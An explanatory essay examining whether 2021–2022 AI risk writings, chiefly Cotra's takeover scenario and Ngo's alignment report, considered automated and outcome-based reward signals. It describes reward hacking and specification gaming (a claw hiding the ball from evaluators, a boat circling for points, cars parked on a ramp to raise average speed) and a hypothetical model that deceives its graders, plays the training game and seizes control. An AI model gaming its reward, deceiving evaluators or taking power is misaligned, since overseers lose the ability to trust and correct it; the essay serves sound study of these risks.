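# What 2021–2022 AI risk forecasts said about automated and outcome-based reward signals

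## Kinds of reward signal, and the texts in question

Reinforcement learning trains a computer model, now usually a neural network, by scoring what it does and adjusting it slightly to make behaviour that scored well more likely. Researchers call this score the reward, or the reward signal, whether it comes from a person pressing a button, a line of code, or another model. Reward hacking is when a model gets a high reward by exploiting a gap between what earns reward and what the designers want.

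In 2021 and 2022 several writers on AI risk tried to predict where such training would lead if companies kept applying it to larger models and harder tasks. Some of them concluded that it could end with AI systems taking power from people, and they wrote a good deal about rewards that come from people. After 2024 much of the training moved from people's preferences to checks that a program can run, such as tests for code and exact answers in mathematics. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes this method, and *OpenReward* (2025) calls it a "foundational paradigm". Reward hacking then drew most attention in models trained against such checks, which raised the question of whether the earlier writers had considered these checks at all.

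### How reward works

Ajeya Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), sets out the mechanics in plain terms. Training runs in episodes, each a string of timesteps. At a timestep the model receives an observation, such as the image on a screen, and takes an action, such as a keystroke; sometimes a reward comes with the next observation. Training pushes the model towards actions that raise the discounted sum of the rewards still to come before the episode ends,

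$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

When a language model answers a single question, the episode can shrink to one answer and one number. For answers that a program can check, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a formula which amounts to maximising

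$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{verify}(y,y^*)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the model's answer, $y^*$ is the reference answer, and "verify" is the program that compares them. The second term is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, that grows as the model in training ($\pi_\theta$) drifts from a reference model ($\pi_{\text{ref}}$), usually the one it started as. A person's rating could replace the program's output without changing the rest of the formula.

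A reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and people can be fooled about whether they got it. *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* (Richard Ngo, 2022) cites a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained a model to grasp a ball with a claw. The model learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people watching, so they rewarded it. Automated tests can also reward the wrong result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* mentions code that passes weak test cases without being correct.

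### Who grades, and what the grade is for

Discussions of reward often run two questions together. One concerns the grader and the other concerns the thing that earns the grade.

The grader may be a person. People are slow and expensive, so developers often have them judge a sample of outputs, usually in pairs, and then train a second network to predict those judgments and to score further outputs in people's place. This second network is the *reward model*. The usual assumption, named after Bradley and Terry, is that the chance of a person preferring output A to output B depends only on the difference between their scores:

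$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

*Human feedback* means reward that comes from people's judgments, either directly or through a reward model.

A *programmatic check* is a fixed program that returns the score, such as a compiler, a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code on a known case), an answer checker, or the scoring code in a game. Recent papers call these rewards "verifiable". The reward is often the sum of two parts, one for a correct answer and one for an answer in the right format.

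A *model grader* is an AI model that scores another model's work. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), each task comes with a list of weighted criteria, with positive weights for things a response should do and negative weights for things it should avoid. The grader determines which criteria the response meets, and these verdicts are combined into one reward. Model graders are useful when a correct answer can take many forms, as a mathematical proof can.

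An *automated reward signal* is any reward that a machine computes without a person judging the particular output. Strictly, this includes the reward model's score, so the category overlaps with human feedback. It makes more sense to class the reward model under human feedback, since it learned to predict what people would think of an output. It repeats the errors of the people it learned from, and adds its own where it predicts their judgments badly.

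*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, points out that nobody can flatter a program that checks whether the tests pass, whereas a learned scorer is an approximation with flaws that can be exploited. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts the absence of reward-model error as the key advantage of programmatic checks, and says they can fail only when a wrong solution passes. But a wrong solution that passes, for example because the test suite leaves out a case, is reward hacking under the ordinary definition. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classifies these signals better, treating reward models, fixed rules and model graders all as proxies for what the designers want.

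Reward signals also differ in what is being rewarded. *Process-based reward* is given for the individual steps of the work, judged before or apart from the result. *Outcome-based reward* is given for the result, whatever steps led to it. Much everyday grading falls between the two, because someone judges whether the finished output seems good before anyone knows whether it works.

Mathematics illustrates the difference. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes how researchers trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct. At first a program checked only the final answer, so a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as a success. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) had people mark every step of the reasoning instead. Performance rose by about 8%, but the marking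 took considerable labour.

In that comparison a program graded outcomes and people graded steps, which makes it easy to suppose that the pairing is natural. It isn't. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, remark that a final answer may be quick to validate by program or by a user's glance, and in either case the feedback is on the outcome. Suppose a model has to write a program that plans the routes of a delivery van. Its developers could reward it in any of these ways:

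| How the reward comes about | Grader | What the grade is for |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer reads the finished program and marks it out of ten | Person | The output, on inspection |
| A network trained on engineers' past marks predicts the mark | Reward model | The output, on inspection |
| The owner of the van looks at the fuel bill after a month and gives a score | Person | The later result |
| Unit tests run the finished program on known addresses | Program | The result: does it work? |
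| A compiler runs after every edit, and each edit that compiles earns a point | Program | The steps |
| An AI model reads the log of edits and scores each one against written criteria | Model grader | The steps |

The owner's score is outcome-based human feedback, while the compiler's points are automated and process-based. Automated grading of steps has also been tested. In a further experiment, Lightman and colleagues used a large trained model as the grader. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and compared the model's grades for steps, its grades for outcomes, and simple checks of final answers. The step grades worked best at every amount of data.

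A real training run can mix several of these. In Cotra's example of a software task, the reward depends on how efficiently the code runs, on bugs that a compiler or a human reviewer catches, and on what people think of the style. So a warning about outcome-based reward is not necessarily a warning about automated reward, and someone can favor human feedback without saying whether people should grade the work or its consequences.

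### The two central texts

Cotra published her post in July 2022 on Cold Takes, the blog of Holden Karnofsky, her colleague at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The version on the forum LessWrong also has long appendices. The post is about "transformative AI", by which she means AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion in research and development.

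In the story, a company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Cotra makes three assumptions. The first is that Magma races to train the most powerful model it can, without stopping short of dangerous abilities. The second is that its training method, which Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), keeps working at larger scale until Alex can advance science by itself. The third is that Magma's safety effort is naive, so staff correct the bad behaviour they can see but take only the most obvious steps against a takeover. In the lab phase, without direct access to the internet, Alex learns first to predict data, then to imitate people, and then by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. It acquires situational awareness, a usable knowledge of what it is, how Magma trains it and who or what grades it. Because the people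 who grade it make systematic mistakes, honesty does not always earn the most reward. Alex comes to play the training game, which means it knowingly does whatever earns the most reward, even when that conflicts with the designers' intent, and takes care to look safe. In the deployment phase, Magma puts a huge number of copies to work on research in the outside world and keeps training them. Technology soon moves faster than people can follow, and the staff fall back on judging the work by crude signs such as rising profits. Eventually the copies can expect to gain more by seizing control than by continuing to please people. This is true if Alex wants reward, because it could then set its reward as high as it liked, and Cotra thinks it is true of most other motives too.

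Cotra claimed only that a takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold. The scenario was not her main forecast, and she expected slower progress and more division of labour between models. She adopted the assumptions about racing and naive safety to clarify what would happen without special precautions. But she put the chance of transformative AI within ten years above 5%, and thought that the sooner it came, the more closely its development would resemble the scenario.

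Ngo's report followed in August 2022, written for people familiar with machine learning. Following Cotra, he walks through one illustrative training process. It produces an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive tasks. In the first of three phases, rewards match human preferences imperfectly, so the model learns a mixture of wanted and unwanted goals. In the second, it becomes situationally aware, and deception becomes advantageous. In the third, humans can no longer adequately supervise the systems, whose behaviour depends mainly on how they extend their existing goals to a larger scale. Throughout, Ngo distinguishes the reward function from the goals it shapes in the model. Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann turned the report into a position paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2024), which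 they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

### Three tests and two readings

Whether a text "considered" a reward signal can mean several things. For each text and signal, it helps to ask separately whether the author excluded the signal, whether the author mentioned it, and whether the argument depends on it. The answers can easily differ. For example, an essay on road deaths may be almost entirely about drunk drivers and mention icy roads only in a footnote, yet rest on a point about braking distances that applies equally well on ice. A reader who counted mentions would wrongly conclude that the essay had little relevance to winter driving.

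The first two tests need only careful reading. The third involves removing the reward signal, or substituting another, and seeing which step of the argument fails. In Cotra's argument, the step to check is the one from grading mistakes to deception. There she describes human evaluators' "systematic errors in judgment", and her examples are people with political biases, blind spots and a weakness for charm.

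On the *literal reading*, "human evaluators" in these texts means people. On the *general reading*, it means any grader with errors that a model can learn to exploit, and people are the example the authors had most reason to discuss. Suppose the model that plans van routes writes code that recognises the test addresses and returns stored answers for them. The argument about human evaluators covers this case on the general reading, but not on the literal one, at least until a person looks at the code and the model has something to hide. Even on the general reading, the grader's errors must depend on what the model does, because a model could not learn to exploit errors that fell at random.

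## What "human feedback on diverse tasks" counted as reward

Cotra's definition of "human feedback on diverse tasks" (HFDT) allows rewards that no person gives by hand. Near the top of her post, she describes HFDT as training a powerful neural network to master many challenging tasks at once, by reinforcement learning on "human feedback and other metrics of performance". In footnote 1 she explains that she kept "human feedback" in the name, although the method also uses other signals, because human judgments are central to it. How central they have to be is harder to work out, because she describes reward in many places and in different words, and sets the outer limit of the method only in footnote 2.

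### Where the lab-phase reward comes from

When Cotra sets up the reinforcement learning, she lists human judgments, a game engine and the outputs of other models as possible sources of reward, and ends the list with "etc". In one entry of a summary table, she lists winning games and proving theorems as ways for Alex to earn reward, along with being helpful to people, telling them what they want to hear, and manipulating them into overrating the work. She doesn't specify there who or what does the scoring, such as whether a person or a program checks the theorems.

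Elsewhere in the body, she describes reward as coming more from people. She says Alex would come to know so much about its own training because much of its reward comes from human evaluations and many episodes probably involve talking with people. In her account of Magma's safety work, humans determine the rewards. If the staff notice bad behaviour, they can change the training data or the way the reward is produced, for instance by telling evaluators to penalise deception more heavily. She also estimates that to start training a model like Alex right away, a team would need a suitable untrained network, enough computing power, and money for a huge amount of human labour "to generate and evaluate tasks". A method that relied mainly on programmatic checks would still need people to write the tasks, but far fewer to evaluate the work.

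In footnote 1, Cotra gives two examples of automated reward signals, whether the model's code compiled and how much computation it used on a task. In another footnote, she notes that Magma might measure the speed of Alex's answers to maths puzzles in time, computation, the amount of human help, or the number of lines in a proof. Cotra's *Appendices* (2022), which accompany the post, contain the most explicit description of the reward. There she restates the approach she expects to end in a takeover as training ever more powerful agents on diverse tasks with "a variety of human feedback and automated rewards".

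Cotra's main text includes automated rewards in HFDT, with the examples of the game engine, the compiler, the running speed of code and the score in a game. Cotra set aside training that uses only automated rewards, but says so only in the notes.

These passages all concern reward in the strict sense, during reinforcement learning in the lab. In the earlier stages, when Alex learns to predict data and imitate people, training only pushes its output to match recorded examples, and nobody grades that output. Deployment later adds signals from results in the outside world.

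### The five example tasks

Cotra writes that in the most straightforward version of the method, Magma chooses tasks and reward signals that get Alex to behave in ways people judge desirable when they inspect its actions and the outcomes. She gives five example tasks, each beginning with "Maybe", so they are only a sketch of a training programme. The table sorts the parts of each reward by grader.

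| Task | What people grade | What a program can score | Grader not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths puzzles, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad | How close the answer is to correct | How quickly Alex answers | |
| Games such as chess, StarCraft, Go and poker | Whether the play looks sensible or intelligent to experts | The score | The probability of winning; the lower reward for winning by cheating |
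| Writing software | Bugs found in review; style and good practice | How efficiently the code runs; bugs that an interpreter or compiler catches | |
| Answering questions | Whether the answer seems truthful and helpful, or false, overconfident or unhelpful | | |
| Advice on business decisions and new products | How reasonable and promising the ideas sound | | How well things go when people act on the advice; the penalty for illegal or immoral plans |

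People grade some part of each of the five tasks. Question answering is the only one for which Cotra mentions no other source of reward. She doesn't say how the sources are weighted, so it's unclear whether the reward for software, for example, depends mostly on the compiler or the reviewer.

In Cotra's post, people score the maths, even though researchers already knew how to check a final answer by program. Jonathan Uesato, whose comparison of process- and outcome-based feedback on maths problems appeared in the same year, had brainstormed an early outline of the post with her. The type of problem probably explains her choice. Olympiad problems usually ask for a proof, and her note about the number of lines in a proof suggests that she had proofs in mind. A proof written in ordinary prose has no reference answer for a program to match, so somebody has to follow the argument. Cotra also wanted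 the reward to rise as the answer came closer to correct, which calls for partial credit, whereas a simple answer checker returns only a pass or a fail.

She does not think people are especially easy to fool in mathematics. In the *Appendices* she considers requiring Alex to justify its actions, and expects this to work well in maths and physics, where arguments and demonstrations are easy to produce and decisive. She is much less hopeful about policy, economics, sociology and parts of biology. The maths example therefore involves a human grading work in a field where, by her own account, human grading is fairly reliable.

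In the software example, people and programs share the work of checking code. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, and an interpreter, which executes code directly, stops at an instruction it can't carry out. Neither will detect the mistake if the delivery van's route-planning program runs smoothly but sends the van to the wrong street. In Cotra's example, only the human reviewer can catch that mistake. Cotra doesn't mention unit tests, although they are the obvious automated way to find it.

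The omission makes little difference to the scope of HFDT, because unit tests and compilers are both programmatic checks, but it does affect which failures come to mind. If only the reviewer judges whether a program gives the right results, the natural worry is that Alex will deceive the reviewer. If a test suite checks the results instead, one would worry first about code that passes the tests but does nothing useful.

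Games already have a score, but Cotra also allows for experts who judge whether the play looks intelligent. Their judgments might lower the reward for a strong move they don't understand. In the business example, part of Alex's reward depends on what happens after people follow its advice, so even the lab phase includes outcome-based reward. Another part depends on how good the idea sounds, and Alex can earn that part before anyone has tried the idea.

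### Deferring to a score

After the examples, Cotra clarifies that "human feedback on diverse tasks" doesn't require rewards to come solely from people's subjective judgments of what Alex did. Evaluators might sometimes "defer entirely to an automated reward". For example, they may use the score to assess how well Alex plays a game, except for considerations such as making sure that Alex doesn't cheat.

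If Alex plays a thousand hands of poker overnight, the game software could count the chips after each hand and send the totals into training as rewards, with no person watching. This is a programmatic check by the definitions used so far. Cotra still includes it in HFDT because people decided to use the score in place of their own judgment on this task, and they could later reverse that decision.

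The exception for cheating complicates this. In the games example, Magma may show Alex an opportunity to cheat without its opponent noticing, and may reward a dishonest win much less than an honest loss. Counting chips can't achieve that, because a chip won by cheating counts as much as any other. Somebody has to watch the game or write a second program that recognises the cheat. Evaluators who keep looking for cheats defer to the score only in part. If they defer to it entirely, any cheat that nobody foresaw will earn the full reward.

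Cotra doesn't address this tension, which is reasonable in a passing remark, but the remark shows she knew a bare score could reward the wrong behaviour and expected people to step in and correct it. In the *Appendices*, she discusses staff who later discover that Alex did something bad for reward, and who replace the reward for that episode with a large negative value. She expects Alex to respond by trying to maximise the number that remains on record after all such revisions. So when evaluators in HFDT defer to an automated reward, such as one from a game engine or a compiler, a person can still overrule it if they find out that it rewarded the wrong behaviour.

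Cotra compares this arrangement to an employee's position. The reward that ultimately matters may be the boss's opinion of the employee's work, but the boss may base that opinion largely on objective figures such as sales volume. The sales figure matters because the boss has chosen to pay attention to it, so a reward can be both human and automated. The comparison also suggests two ways the reward can go wrong. A salesman can charm the boss, or he can inflate his sales figures by persuading friendly customers to order goods in December and return them in January. The second method misleads the boss about his work without any flattery.

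The analogy fits a company whose staff regularly review what the scores are rewarding much better than one that sets up a check and leaves it to run. A boss who reads the sales figures also meets the salesman, hears from customers, and can discount a suspicious month before deciding on a bonus. In a training run, each score can change the model before anyone has looked at the score, and thousands of episodes may have reinforced a pattern by the time somebody notices it.

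### What made the method a baseline

Cotra calls the plain version of her method *baseline* HFDT because it combines techniques that developers had already used to train state-of-the-art models. The first she lists, predicting the next word or image, had produced the language models GPT-3 and PaLM and the image generator DALL-E. The second, imitating people, had served as a first step in training models such as AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft. The third, reinforcement learning from human feedback, had taught models to follow instructions, answer questions by searching the internet, and move around a virtual environment. The fourth, reinforcement learning from automated rewards, has a longer history, she says, and had trained many bots that play video games.

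Cotra lists automated reward among the method's ingredients and describes it as older than human feedback, which is good evidence that it belongs to the method. Alex would differ from existing models in the variety and difficulty of its tasks, the amount and quality of its data, and the size and design of its network. A team could start work on Alex without inventing a fundamentally new technique.

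She gives two examples of training that would fall outside the baseline. One is feedback on the model's internal computation, rather than on its actions or their outcomes. Researchers might learn to read what the network is thinking, or add a term to the training objective that penalises some feature of its thinking, such as the time it takes to think of an answer, on the theory that a lie is more likely after a longer delay. This is in some tension with footnote 1, where she accepts the amount of computation spent on a task as an ordinary automated signal, so that a model may earn more reward for solving a maths puzzle with less computation. Engineers could take almost the same measurement in both cases, but it falls within the baseline only when it is used to reward efficiency rather than to detect lying.

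Cotra's other example is a family of techniques meant to help human supervisors keep up with a model that is becoming more capable than they are. One of these is debate, in which models argue against each other and a person judges. She excludes only "advanced" versions, meaning those reliable enough that Alex, the model in training, can't find ways to deceive its supervisors. She admits the boundary is fuzzy. WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions, already let people consult an AI, and one could call that a simple form of such help. She expects even baseline HFDT to contain simple elements of these ideas. The baseline can therefore include a model that helps with grading, as long as Alex can still find ways to deceive the supervisors who use it.

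In the *Appendices*, Cotra lists "non-baseline" ideas that might help more. She suggests training evaluators to resist manipulation and telling them to base rewards mainly or wholly on whether the model followed honest procedures, not on whether it got good results. Baseline graders may look at Alex's actions as well as the outcomes, so they can give some credit for method, but a company that rewarded only the method would no longer be following the baseline. She also lists as non-baseline a scheme that rewards one model for finding inputs that trick another into believing a takeover is possible.

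Cotra excludes her two main examples because nobody had yet used them successfully to train state-of-the-art models. Since she judges techniques by what had been done as of 2022, a technique could qualify later by becoming common. Automated reward already qualified because it had been used to train game-playing bots. A technique can also fall outside the baseline and still be part of HFDT. For example, if Magma added a reliable form of debate to its human ratings, it would still be training on human feedback, but not in the way Cotra's argument assumes.

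### The outer limit and some hard cases

Cotra concedes that HFDT is not the only route to transformative AI, and in footnote 2 she mentions three others. Developers could train many small, specialised models and chain them together by hand, use "100% automated reward signals", or write transformative AI as an ordinary program, without any training. She lists these routes to set the scope of the post and doesn't say whether they would be safer. In footnote 1 she agrees that adding human feedback is better than relying on fully automated signals, so her reason for leaving out the automated route was clearly not that she thought it harmless.

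A formula helps to show what this excludes. Suppose that the reward on task $i$ is a mixture of a human score $h_i$ and an automated score $a_i$,

$$r_i=w_i\,h_i+(1-w_i)\,a_i$$

where the weight $w_i$ lies between 0 and 1. When evaluators defer entirely to the score in a game, $w_i$ is 0 for that game, and Cotra counts the run as HFDT. Footnote 2 rules out a run in which $w_i$ is 0 for every task. Between these two cases she sets no minimum, either for the weights or for the number of tasks with a human part.

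Suppose a company uses unit tests and answer checkers in 95% of training episodes and human ratings in the other 5%. Footnote 2 doesn't exclude this run. Whether it matches the rest of Cotra's description depends on what the ratings do, because she expects human feedback to play "an essential role", and a small share of the training can be essential. If the ratings teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and the company couldn't sell it otherwise, the run looks like HFDT. If the ratings only improve the layout of the answers, it is HFDT in a technical sense at most.

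In either case, Cotra's assumption that much of Alex's reward comes from human evaluations would no longer hold. She uses this assumption to argue that Alex would learn what its graders look for, what they fail to understand, and which biases they have. A model that spent 95% of its episodes on tests would get far less of that information from its rewards. It could still learn about people from its reading, which she also mentions, and it would presumably learn a good deal about tests.

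**A model grader trained on human ratings** is the ordinary reward model, and it has to fall inside "human feedback on diverse tasks" (HFDT). If its scores counted as automated in the sense of footnote 2, a run in which it supplied every reward would be 100% automated, and the standard technique for learning from human feedback would fall outside HFDT. Cotra can't have meant to exclude that technique, since she lists it among the ingredients of the baseline.

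A general-purpose AI model that grades against written criteria is harder to classify. It can provide part of the reward, because Cotra includes "outputs of other models" among the sources without any condition. She doesn't discuss a run in which it provides all of the reward, where people would have written the criteria but would not judge any particular output. In another footnote, she considers whether models almost as intelligent as Alex could help supervise it, and thinks they might do a better job than humans. She calls this the most important possible exception to her view that the argument carries over to more realistic scenarios, though she doubts that anyone could easily turn the idea into a workable strategy. She is discussing risk there, not the definition, but she evidently thought that replacing human graders with capable models could change the outcome.

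**A test suite written by people.** In the *Appendices*, Cotra says she had been writing as if specific, designated humans always controlled Alex's reward in the lab. A footnote describes them as people who "either deliver reward directly or write code that delivers reward". An engineer who writes a test suite fits this description, so the post's references to humans who control the reward include people who act through a program.

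Tests do not count as human feedback just because people write them. People write the code behind practically every automated reward, including the scoring code of a video game. If that were enough, almost no reward signal would be fully automated, and footnote 2 would exclude almost nothing. The footnote in the *Appendices* concerns who controls the reward, while footnote 2 concerns what the reward consists of. Together, they put a test suite inside HFDT when it is one signal among several, and outside when such tests supply every reward.

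Cotra's definition leaves one case unclear. Suppose a company trains a model only on tests, but its staff read samples of the model's work every week and rewrite any test that has rewarded something they dislike. This matches Cotra's general account of the baseline almost word for word, since the staff inspect actions and outcomes and choose reward signals that lead to behaviour they judge desirable. However, footnote 2 excludes this training run, and the footnote should probably take precedence because it is more explicit. But the staff's opinions still reach the model through the weekly test revisions, and Cotra never specifies how directly a human judgment must act on the model to count as feedback.

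## Why the scenario concentrated on human judgment

Cotra's method includes compilers and game scores, but the graders are people in her explanation of how Alex would come to deceive them. She gives her reasons in footnote 1, which combines a forecast about how companies will train powerful models, a report of what other researchers believe, and her own opinion of human feedback.

### One forecast and a choice of audience

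Cotra forecasts that developers will train powerful models on a mixture of human feedback and automated signals, and that human feedback will be "especially important". Later training runs can support or contradict this forecast, but she doesn't specify the proportions of the mixture. A company that trained mainly on unit tests and used human ratings only to make the model follow instructions could therefore be evidence for or against it.

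She concentrates on the dangers of human feedback because there is "more contention" about them among machine-learning researchers. Many researchers, she reports, agree that fully automated signals carry a high risk of misalignment, in which the model pursues something its designers didn't want, but are mostly optimistic about human feedback. She agrees that adding human feedback is an improvement, but still considers the default version highly dangerous.

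Cotra's forecast could fail and her choice of subject could still have been right for her readers in 2022. A doctor in a town where everybody boils the river water but drinks straight from the well would sensibly write a pamphlet about the well. If the townspeople later stopped boiling the river water, the pamphlet would be little help to them, but that wouldn't show that the doctor was wrong about the well or wrong to write about it.

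Those readers were researchers and executives at AI companies. As far as she could tell, many of them didn't think a takeover was likely in her scenario. She had spoken to a few researchers who thought the scenario was more probable than she did but considered the risk much smaller. In the *Appendices*, she says she hopes the post will prompt people who are optimistic about the method to explain where her argument goes wrong.

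The post suggests that Cotra also wrote about human feedback because these readers saw it as the way to fix a model's faults. She expects human feedback and ordinary safety testing to eliminate the faults that keep a company from selling a model, such as prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm, and expensive mistakes like deleting an entire codebase. A company that cared about safety in general, but not about takeover in particular, could fix these and deploy the model with a clear conscience. So to worry such a company, Cotra had to show that human feedback could fail.

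### What programs had rewarded by 2022

Cotra cites nobody in footnote 1 for the agreement about automated signals. In footnote 38, she lists work on models that found unintended ways to earn reward. Readers can only infer researchers' views from this work, since it documents what the models did, but it shows what a well-read researcher could have known in July 2022.

One item on her list is DeepMind's *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which had collected around 60 cases in which a system met its objective as literally specified without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. In a boat-racing game, the designers added a reward for hitting green blocks along the track to help the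 agent learn the course, but the agent went round in circles hitting the same blocks and never finished the race. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics.

These failures have different causes. The Lego reward left out part of the desired result, the boat was rewarded for an intermediate step toward the result, and the walking robot's designers made a wrong assumption about their simulator. Krakovna and colleagues expected such problems to become harder as algorithms improved, because a better algorithm can find an intricate loophole that a worse one misses.

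A collection like this can't show how often automated rewards fail, because nobody submits the agents that did what their designers wanted. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied the problem more systematically using four simulated tasks: controlling cars on a highway, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards, or proxies, for these tasks and paired each with a "true" reward representing what the designer wanted. They trained agents on the proxies and scored them on the true rewards. They repeated this with neural networks whose parameter counts varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

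| Task | Fault in the proxy | Did the true reward fall in larger models? | Was the fall sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too small a penalty for harm to health | No | No |
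| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies led larger models to do worse on the true reward, and in four of those cases performance dropped suddenly. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, a capability threshold at which the agent's behaviour changes qualitatively. In the highway example, the designer wants short commutes but rewards high average speed. The smaller models let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed traffic a little, while the larger ones kept the car stopped on the ramp.

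Some invented numbers show why this pays. If nine cars on the highway slow from 100 to 80 kilometres an hour to let a tenth car in at the same speed, the average over all ten is 80. If the tenth car stays parked on the ramp, the average is

$$\frac{9\times 100+0}{10}=90$$

The reward goes up, and one commuter never gets home.

Average speed was a particularly bad proxy because it moved against the true reward even in ordinary driving. In most of the other cases, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, sometimes strongly, but some of these proxies still led to reward hacking. Checking that the two measures usually rose and fell together would therefore have falsely reassured a designer. Training length mattered as well as network size. In Riverraid, when the reward gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger models did no harm, but longer training did, after a period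 in which both the proxy and the true reward had improved.

This is good evidence that a stronger learner can do more damage with a faulty automated reward, but much weaker evidence for the "high risk of misalignment" in footnote 1. Pan and colleagues introduced the faults deliberately, and four of the nine still caused no trouble as the models grew. Some of their true rewards are also debatable. In the diabetes task, the larger models lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, which counted as failure because the true reward was based on the patient's expenses. Many patients would choose that treatment. The agents were also very different from Alex. In the average-speed task, the network the researchers trusted to behave acceptably had a single hidden layer of four units. None of the agents had any concept of being in training, let alone a reason to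 hide its behavior.

Cotra would be unlikely to base a prediction of takeover on such results. In the *Appendices* she compares the problem to that of aliens who can experiment only on mice but want to know whether the humans about to land on their planet will conquer them. She is more hopeful about experiments on small models than the analogy suggests, but says she takes the analogy more seriously than most machine-learning researchers do.

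### Failures under human feedback

Researchers had also recorded failures under human feedback, starting with one of the first demonstrations of the method. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes joint work with DeepMind in which a person repeatedly watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. The agent learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of the person's time. The researchers had also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant jump. In some Atari games, human feedback guided the agent better than the game's own score did.

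In the same project, a claw fooled the people watching it by hovering between the camera and the ball. The agent learned this by trial and error, without needing to know anything about cameras or observers. OpenAI solved the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

The claw example can support optimism, since people noticed the mistake and corrected it easily, as engineers routinely do. It can also support pessimism, since the correction depended on somebody seeing, from outside the evaluators' view, that the claw was holding nothing. Cotra's argument concerns a model that understands its evaluators well enough to find errors nobody is in a position to notice. The example shows that training against human approval can produce the appearance of success, but not how often people would miss the deception if the model were more capable than they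 were.

The claw was also one of several such failures. Krakovna and colleagues recommend learning the reward from human feedback, since it is often easier to recognise a good result than to define one, but they give the claw as an example of how this can fail. Pan and colleagues list several failures of reward models. In three Atari games, agents trained against a fixed reward model eventually earned high predicted scores and low real ones. In Pong, an agent learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. When researchers trained a language model too hard against a reward model for summaries, people judged its summaries worse.

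By mid-2022, people who followed the field knew that human feedback was vulnerable to reward hacking. They disagreed about whether humans could keep correcting such failures as models improved.

### How far the agreement went

Researchers had warned that hand-written rewards could be dangerous. OpenAI presented its 2017 method as a step towards removing the need for people to write goal functions, since a slightly wrong goal could lead to "undesirable and even dangerous behavior". DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* contains almost the same warning, but it describes the same project, so the two announcements count as one statement. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) included reward gaming among its test problems for learning agents. It scored each agent with a separate performance function that the agent couldn't see, a precaution that makes sense only if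 one expects the visible reward to be misleading.

These views come from a fairly small circle. Jan Leike worked on the human-preferences project, the gridworlds and DeepMind's catalogue. Victoria Krakovna worked on the last two. Cotra credits Paul Christiano, who co-wrote OpenAI's announcement, with the most influence on her views about alignment, and Open Philanthropy, where she worked, supported Steinhardt's research. These ties don't make the findings less sound, but they show that the agreement about hand-written rewards was among people who already worked on safety, while Cotra's claim was about "many researchers" in a much larger field. She may well have been right about them, based on conversations she doesn't describe.

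Cotra also reported optimism about human feedback, but the evidence for this is harder to date. The fullest statement is Jan Leike's essay on OpenAI's strategy, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike mentions ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022, so he wrote the essay at least four months after Cotra's post, and it can't be what she had in mind. But he had worked on human feedback since 2017, he thanks Cotra for discussions of the topic, and his position looks much like the one she describes.

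A few years earlier, Leike recalls, the likely path to human-level AI seemed to be training agents from scratch in games and simulated worlds to maximise simple scores such as survival or wins. Those agents would have known little about human values and taken a lot of effort to align. Language models seemed to him much easier to align because they had already learned a lot about what people care about. He was also impressed by InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Training on about 50,000 human comparisons had raised people's ratings of it as much as making the model over 100 times larger would have.

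But Leike doesn't expect ordinary human feedback to be enough indefinitely. He writes that models will at some point learn to fool their human evaluators, and he places his hopes on AI systems that help people evaluate. He cites an experiment in which criticism written by a model helped people find 50% more flaws. Cotra had left reliable help of this kind out of her baseline, so they disagreed less about unaided human graders than her footnote suggests, and more about whether better methods would be ready in time and whether companies would use them.

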